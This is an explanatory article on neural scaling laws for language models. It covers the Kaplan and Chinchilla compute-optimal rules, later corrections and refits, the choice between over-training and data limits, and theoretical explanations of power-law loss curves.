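Transformers can also differ from one another in slope. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues tried versions that pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, and these did slightly better for their number of parameters but slightly worse for their compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) obtained larger exponents for loss against compute by changing the design, especially by using networks that grow during training. One such network, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a collection of language tests using about a twentieth of the compute. These later studies measure slopes against compute, whereas the Baidu team measured them against data, so they don't contradict its results. But they do mean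 that comparing two designs at small scale can mislead.

### Stopping before convergence

Developers had usually trained a network until its loss almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues advised training a much larger network and stopping early. Their argument used a formula for a model that is part of the way through training on unlimited text:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss the model would reach after endless training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping at S. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model gets fewer updates. If the model is 1% larger, the first term falls by 0.077% and the second rises by about 0.76%. These changes cancel when the second term is 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about a tenth. The most efficient run therefore ends while the loss is still about 10% above the value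 it would reach with endless training.

The team assumed that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was within 2% of the converged value. A model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute, because large models learn more from each token. The largest network in the study needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest to reach a given loss.

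They found that as the compute budget C grows, the best model size increases as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 5.4 times as large (10^0.73) and is trained on 1.9 times as much data (10^0.27). By their fit, the best model for one petaflop/s-day has 1.3 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens, while the best for ten petaflop/s-days has 7.0 billion parameters and is trained on 37 billion tokens. (C is again the compute needed with small batches, and a run at the critical batch size uses twice as much.) The number of updates grows only as C^0.03, so even a billion times the compute would need fewer than twice as many. The additional data would go mainly into larger batches, which can be split across many processors, so a much larger run need not take much longer.

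By their formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a model at the small end of this range, since it is cheaper to run.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues summed up their advice as "Big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, recommending much more data. The 2020 paper recommended stopping runs before convergence, but one of its caveats, which turned out to be relevant, was that the team had not tried higher learning rates in such runs.

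### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues, many of them from the same OpenAI team, tested whether the laws applied only to language. They converted other kinds of data into sequences of tokens and trained Transformers to predict the next token. A 32-by-32-pixel image, with three colour values for each pixel, became 3,072 tokens. For mathematics, they used a program that generates problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and probability, and measured the loss only on the characters of the answer.

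| Data | Floor, in nats per token | Exponent for N | Exponent for C | Best model size grows as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | None fitted | 0.070 | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 by 8 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 by 16 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.16 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 by 32 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

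A power law with a floor fitted every kind of data except language, for which the team used a power law alone. A curve looks shallower before its floor is subtracted, so the small exponents for language are not directly comparable with the others. For images, the exponent makes a large difference to the compute needed. Coming within 1 nat per image of the floor would take about 1,900 petaflop/s-days at 8 by 8 pixels, or about half the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It would take 17 billion petaflop/s-days at 16 by 16 and about 3 × 10^26 at 32 by 32.

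The last column surprised the team, who had not expected the best model size to grow at nearly the same rate for pixels, video frames and algebra as for words. This may be a general property of Transformers, but Henighan's group also used one form of learning-rate schedule for every kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues later partly blamed that schedule for the 2020 advice on language. The best network shape did vary with the data. The best networks for images and mathematics were much deeper and narrower than those for language, with a width-to-depth ratio of about 5 to 10 instead of 100.

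In mathematics, the floor cannot be unpredictability in the data, since each problem has one right answer. The figure in the table comes from a test with harder problems than those in training, so it reflects how far the models failed to apply what they had learned. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they did better on problems like those in training. When models of different sizes had the same loss on the training problems, they did about equally well on the harder ones. The trend excludes two types of probability problem, on which some larger models had a higher loss than smaller ones.

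A network could still have much to learn when its loss had flattened near the floor. When the team retrained its 32-by-32 image models to name the object in a picture, the error kept falling as a power law of model size, even for models whose loss on predicting pixels had almost levelled off. In making the last small improvements in pixel prediction, the models had apparently learned much of what distinguishes one object from another.

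Later image generators follow similar curves. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) describes a model that predicts an image from coarse to fine instead of pixel by pixel. The model's loss and error rate fit power laws in model size and compute.

### Where the trends had to break

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a conflict between their laws for compute and data. It arose because they recommended growing the data so slowly as compute C increased. At that rate, the loss could fall only as about C^−0.03 under the data law, but it fell as C^−0.050 under the compute law. Henighan's group found the same conflict for small images, so the cause was not specific to language.

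Henighan and colleagues suggested that performance improves steeply with compute partly because larger models learn more from the same data. A small model does not learn everything it could from a single pass through its data, but a larger one gets closer. Once a model learns nearly all it can from a single pass, the compute curve has to bend and follow the shallower data curve, and the best balance between model size and data would probably change as well. They considered this hypothesis plausible but left testing it to others.

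The crossing point was hard to locate because changing one exponent by 5% moved it a long way, and exponents depend on how researchers fit them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, reports that every part of the fitting procedure varies across published work. GPT-3 was the first test at a much larger scale, though still short of the estimated crossing. Brown and colleagues found that the loss departed only slightly from the predicted curve over two more orders of magnitude of compute.

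## How should a training budget be split between model size and data?

Developers followed the 2020 advice and spent most of their additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind listed five of the largest language models published between 2020 and 2022, which ranged from 137 billion to 530 billion parameters. Four of them had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were much too large for the compute spent on them, and that smaller models trained on more text would have performed better.

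### Three ways to find the best split

The team did a little over 400 training runs, each on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They used the losses to estimate, in three ways, how the best model size and amount of data grow with compute.

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, spanning a factor of 16, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and the number of tokens it had used.
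2. They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, with fewer tokens for the larger ones. At a given budget the losses form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size.
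3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best split from it.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Parabolas | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

By all three methods, a developer who doubles the size of a model should roughly double the training text too. The parabola method gave similar exponents for model size on another collection of web text (0.50) and on computer code (0.53). The difference from the 2020 rule grows quickly with the budget:

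| Increase in compute | Size, 2022 rule | Data, 2022 rule | Size, 2020 rule | Data, 2020 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 10 times | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 32 times | 155 times | 6.5 times |

The 2022 rule keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant at about 20, while the 2020 rule reduces it by a factor of 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute.

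### Deriving the split from the formula

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best split for a compute budget C follows from it in five steps.

1. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens.
2. Substituting this for D leaves N as the only unknown: L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.
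3. A larger N shrinks the A term and enlarges the B term. At the lowest loss the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero: −αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.
4. Multiplying by N and putting D back gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
5. Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The equation in step 4 is the condition that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived in 2019 but did not test. The two exponents in step 5 add to 1 because N × D has to equal C/6. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. The published β is a little smaller than α, so doubling the data shrinks the data term by a smaller fraction than doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term. Data therefore has to grow slightly faster than model size to keep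 the two sides of the equation equal.

When the budget is split optimally, the formula predicts that the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published constants, αβ/(α+β) is about 0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The three methods put the best size for Gopher's budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team built Chinchilla at the top of that range. The formula predicts these losses, in nats per token:

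| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which adds 0.031 nats to the predicted loss, but its additional training text removes 0.088. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget explains little of the net improvement. With 1.2 trillion training tokens, it would have had the same 6ND as Gopher and a predicted loss of 1.944.

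Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, after 64 examples) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
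| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher in 51 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Chinchilla needs a quarter of Gopher's computation for each token it processes or generates.

The comparison tests more than the split, because DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a newer optimiser, a modified tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its weights. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. At 10^21 FLOP, DeepMind used the same settings to train a model with 4.74 billion parameters, about the size the 2020 rule recommends, and one with 2.80 billion, about the size DeepMind's own analysis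 recommends. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### An error in the published fit

The three methods agreed less well than their exponents suggest. For a model with a trillion parameters, the training curves gave an estimate of 21 trillion tokens, the parabolas 27 trillion, and the formula 94 trillion.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They had no access to DeepMind's data, so they recovered about 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants:

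L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The published constants had two faults. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why they had reported the exponent for model size as lying between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

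The constants matter a great deal for the recommended split. For the compute that DeepMind counted for Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the equations in step 5 give these results:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

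The refitted formula agrees with the other two methods and almost exactly with the model DeepMind built. The error therefore affected people who used the formula, but not the case for Chinchilla. The refit shrinks Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher, with a predicted loss of 1.974 against Gopher's 2.000. Even so, a run that split its compute well between model size and data could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

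The ratio of 20 is approximate. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for budgets above 10^26 FLOP, the data are consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which higher-quality training text lowered the best ratio. The best ratio also depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that when the tokenizer changes, the best number of tokens per parameter changes too, but the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant.

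Other checks have mostly supported the 2022 result. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used.

The parabola method is also flawed, because the valleys are not exactly parabolas. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to published data from Meta's Llama 3 and found that it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this error would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The waste is small relative to the error in the split because the valley is shallow near its lowest point.

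The formula is least reliable when size and data are far out of balance. Because it adds a term for size to a term for data, it predicts the same benefit from more data for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 training runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which makes the effect of data depend on model size, as it does in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. On their own runs, this cut the prediction error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

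### Why the 2020 and 2022 results disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule for the difference between their exponent of 0.50 and the earlier 0.73. Two studies in 2024 tested this explanation, and neither supported it.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the 2020 set-up and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Their starting point corresponds to an exponent of 0.88, which is what Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size to get 0.73. These are the results on one of their two datasets:

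| Set-up | Exponent for best model size |
| --- | --- |
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models in the recreation and about 90% for the smallest.

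Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run. At low budgets, the best run for a small model would have ended before warm-up did, so these models needed extra tokens just to finish it. Every model also used the same batch size, which was so large that the best small models would have had only a few hundred updates.

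All three faults made the best model for a small budget look smaller than it was, while hardly affecting the estimates for large budgets. A line through the points then rises too steeply, and a developer who extends it to a budget thousands of times larger ends up with a model that is far too big. After correcting the faults, Porian and colleagues predicted a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size for Chinchilla's budget, using a constant learning rate. Learning-rate decay still lowers the loss, so developers have good reason to use it, but it barely changes the best split between model size and data.

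Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain most of the difference between the two laws. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of the model size, N, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had counted them. In the models Hoffmann's team used, the total is roughly the number of non-embedding parameters plus 47,491 times that number's cube root. A network with 100,000 non-embedding parameters therefore has about 2.2 million embedding parameters. With 10 million non-embedding parameters, the two counts are about equal, and with a billion, the embeddings add only about 5%. As small networks grow, the count without embeddings therefore rises by a much larger percentage than the total.

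Pearce and Song used the 2022 formula to simulate training curves for models in the size range of the 2020 study. They then excluded embedding parameters and fitted a power law for how the best model size grows with compute. The exponent was 0.74 with the formula's published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny networks, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

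Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the counting method, while Porian and colleagues found in their experiments that warm-up and optimiser settings matter about as much as counting. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point because their runs were close in scale to the 2020 study's and used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's. Both groups agree that the 2022 exponent is right and that the error came from extrapolating from small models.

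### Why developers use more data than the rule says

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores what happens afterwards, when a popular model may process trillions of tokens for its users at a cost of about 2N FLOP each. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and more training text can make up for its size. The refitted formula shows how much text a smaller model would need to match Chinchilla's predicted loss:

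| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 | 0.25 |

Halving the model's size without losing performance takes 30% more training compute but halves the compute needed to run it. The smaller model uses less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Halving the size again takes much more training compute, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of training text would be enough to match the original model.

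*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added running costs to the formula and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. The team trained 47 models to check this, and quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But they also found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at such high ratios, so the last row of the table is probably optimistic.

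The practice spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to 2025. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be around 400 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ratio for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* gives the ratios for Nemotron-4 and Qwen2. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model from Bilibili, a Chinese video company.

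| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 20 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 26 |
| Llama 3, largest version | 405 billion | 39 |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 96 |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 1,500 |
| Llama 3, small version | 8 billion | 1,900 |

The ratio of training data to model size depends on what a model is for, as the two versions of Llama 3 show. Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest model of a family near the compute-optimal point and deliberately over-train the small and medium ones.

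Some of the highest ratios of tokens to parameters belong to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion per token, so counting only the active parameters makes its ratio nearly six times as high. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, and OpenAI says training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. If nearly all of that was pretraining at 40% of peak speed, the model processed roughly 90 to 190 trillion tokens, or about 18,000 to 37,000 per active parameter. The true figure is lower if the hours include later stages of training.

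### How much text is there?

Chinchilla's rule made data as important as compute, and the supply of text is limited. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget calls for 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute would require 3.2 times as much text, and over-training would require even more.

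Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the total stock of public text written by people and compared it with the growth of training sets. If the trends continued, the largest training sets would match the stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers over-trained their models. The forecast covers only public text and assumes that developers need new text, although they can train on the same text more than once.

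Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis covered training runs that used each document at most once, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much repeated data helps and extended the formula to account for its declining value. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their findings, repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to about four passes through the data. Further repetition brings useful gains until about 16 passes, and the gains end at about 40. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the training text let them scale about twice as far.

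A later version of the formula, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), treats repeated and machine-written text alike:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or artificial ones, and η, between 0 and 1, is how much one of these is worth relative to a new token. With a trillion new tokens, 3 trillion repeated ones and an η of 0.5, the model learns as if it had 2.5 trillion new tokens. η depends on the size of the model, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the ratio of derived text to new text.

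Better training methods can also get more out of limited data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly masked parts of the input during training, which discourages a model from memorising text it sees repeatedly. They estimate that this had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. A developer following the Chinchilla rule would need that much more data after increasing compute only 1.7-fold.

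The other way to extend the supply of training text is to have a language model write more, usually by rephrasing existing documents. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a 2025 study that trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and artificial text. Among the mixtures that included rephrased documents, the best contained about 30% rephrased text. Training on rephrased documents alone gave worse results than training on natural text. In another study, the benefit of artificial mathematics texts levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

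*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports better results with a method that keeps the artificial text close to the original documents and adapts it to the model being trained. At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, models trained this way outperformed models trained on the same amount of unique, human-written text. A good rewriting of a document can therefore teach a small model more than a new document would. This may not hold for the largest models, which are hundreds of times bigger, since the 300-billion-token plateau came sooner for larger models than for smaller ones.

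## Why does loss fall as a power law?

The formulas of 2020 and 2022 describe how loss falls but not why. Theory from the 1990s mostly gave exponents between 1/2 and 1, but those measured on deep networks are usually much smaller. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, counts at least three distinct explanations for these smaller exponents. Most explanations derive the exponent from a property of the data, while a newer group derives it from the network and how it learns.

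### Dividing up a surface

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static. Natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, so they lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a trained network maps its data to a manifold of d dimensions and uses extra parameters to divide that manifold into smaller regions. The power law's exponent follows in four steps.

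1. Covering the surface with small cubes of side s takes about 1/s^d cubes. If each cube needs a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to 1/s^d, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. A network of rectified linear units is made of linear pieces. Within a cube, the gap between a smooth function and the best linear approximation shrinks as s².
3. The squared error therefore shrinks as s⁴. So does the reducible part of the cross-entropy, which for small gaps is proportional to the gap squared.
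4. Putting N back gives a reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore about 4/d, or larger if the function to be learned has some simple structure. Doubling the parameters halves the reducible loss when d = 4, but when d = 40, halving it takes 1,024 times as many parameters. Halving the side of the cubes when d = 40 takes about a trillion times as many, so even an enormous increase in size changes the network's resolution only slightly. This would also explain why the power law holds over such a wide range of sizes.

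To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d without using the exponent. For each input, they treated the numbers in a network's last hidden layer as the coordinates of a point, then compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is at least twice as far away as the nearest for a fraction 1/2^d of the points, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

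They then trained student networks to imitate teacher networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent. Two more specific predictions also held. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent changed to 2p/d. When the task was the sum of two unrelated tasks, one with three inputs and one with six, the exponent matched that of the harder task alone, not the one expected from the combined dimension.

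The evidence from real data is weaker. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 images fitted the prediction well. For language, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but measurements on the smallest GPT-2 model gave at least 90. That is consistent with 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, but not as an estimate of it. The measuring method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. The mismatch grows if the loss has a floor. The refitted Chinchilla formula includes one, and its exponent of 0.348 for model size would imply only 11 or 12 dimensions.

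In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to data. With D random examples on a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d), so loss should fall with the same exponent for data as for parameters. The exponent for data did not visibly change when they merged the 100 categories of an image collection into broader ones, but it changed a lot when they added noise to images. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the shape of the input data than on the labels. On standard image collections, however, the match between the exponent and the measured dimension was unclear.

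Bahri and colleagues also explained when the older exponent of 1 appears. If a network has far more examples than parameters, the remaining effect of data comes from chance variation in the sample, and it shrinks as 1/D for any smooth loss. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that in linear models the two kinds of exponent always occur together. The exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, and the exponent for the plentiful one is 1.

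### Learning common things first

Much of the knowledge in text seems to come in separate pieces, such as the capital of Mongolia, that a model either learns or doesn't. Some pieces are useful far more often than others. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the first. In a more general version, the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/k^(1+α).

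Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a simple learner, a table that memorises the label of every item it sees and fails only on new ones. After n examples, an item of probability θ has a (1 − θ)^n chance of still being missing from the table, so the expected error is the sum of θ(1 − θ)^n over all items. If the items are Zipf-distributed, with the i-th most common having probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), this sum falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), and the exponent can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on α.

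Even this learner's error does not always follow a power law. With a limited number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If each item is rarer than the last by a constant factor, it falls as 1/n. The smaller exponents of real networks require a long tail of rare items.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from memorised items to skills and facts, which they called quanta. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used ones first, and that the frequencies of use follow a power law. A model that has learned the first n quanta then loses only on uses of the rest. Those uses are a sum of 1/k^(1+α) over every k above n, which is approximately

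1/(α × n^α)

If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network must see some minimum number of examples of each quantum to learn it. The n-th quantum appears in a share of examples proportional to 1/n^(1+α), so learning the first n takes data proportional to n^(1+α). The loss therefore falls with dataset size D as D^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as Hutter's.

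This example uses α = 1 and a minimum of ten examples per quantum. Each use of an unlearned quantum adds one nat of loss, so the second column is also the reducible loss in nats.

| Quanta learned | Share of uses not yet learned | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.058 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 16 million |

Learning ten times as many quanta cuts the loss to about a tenth. Doing so requires ten times the parameters but a hundred times the examples, so the scaling exponent is 1 for parameters and 1/2 for data.

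Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to match their assumptions. In each of its 500 puzzles, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, but the average loss over all of them fell smoothly, at roughly the predicted rates.

They then looked for quanta in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Its loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank to the power −1.083. They grouped 10,000 correct predictions of the smallest model by whether the same parameters affected them, and the group sizes fell with rank to the power of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which makes this a very weak test, since the result would have agreed with any loss exponent from about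 0.04 to 0.44.

Other evidence counts against the simplest version of the theory. On most individual tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than in a single drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The theory also requires the exponent for data to be smaller than the one for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters is 0.348, from which the theory predicts 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents were slightly larger than parameter exponents in almost all published cases. One likely fault in the model of Michaud and colleagues is that parameters and data limit the number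 of quanta separately, whereas larger real networks learn more from the same data.

### Power-law spectra

A third approach applies whether knowledge is continuous or comes in pieces. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The list of these variances is the dataset's spectrum. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) plotted the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and of Wikipedia text that GPT-2 had converted into lists of numbers. In both, the i-th variance fell roughly as 1/i^(1+α) over a few orders of magnitude. No gap separated a few informative directions from the noise, so a model could always gain a little by including more directions.

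They then solved a random-feature model, which passes its input through fixed random functions and trains only a final linear layer. Because the training is ordinary linear regression, they could calculate the test loss for large numbers of features and examples. The number of features or examples, whichever is smaller, determines how many directions the model can use. The model doesn't capture the variance in the remaining directions. The sum of this variance is the same tail sum as for the quanta, so the loss again falls with exponent α.

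The random functions have to be nonlinear to extend the power law beyond 3,072 independent directions, the most that linear functions of 3,072 pixel values can produce. The data must also contain a power law, a condition Maloney and colleagues summarised as "power-law in, power-law out". Data without structure produced no scaling law.

Maloney and colleagues' model implies, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. It also predicts that the power law ends once either the features or the examples outnumber the dimensions of the hidden space that generated the data. Maloney and colleagues could choose the number of dimensions for their artificial data, but they did not know it for real images or text.

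The main weakness of the random-feature model is that real networks learn their features. The model shows that a scaling law can exist without feature learning, but not that feature learning leaves the exponent unchanged. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

### Too many features for the space

The superposition explanation is based on how a network stores information internally. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. It seems to store a feature, such as "this word is a place name", as a direction in that m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but models store far more than m features. The directions therefore overlap, and reading one feature picks up some interference from others.

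Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued that the loss from limited width therefore falls as 1/m. Feature frequencies mainly affect the size of this loss and have little effect on how fast it falls.
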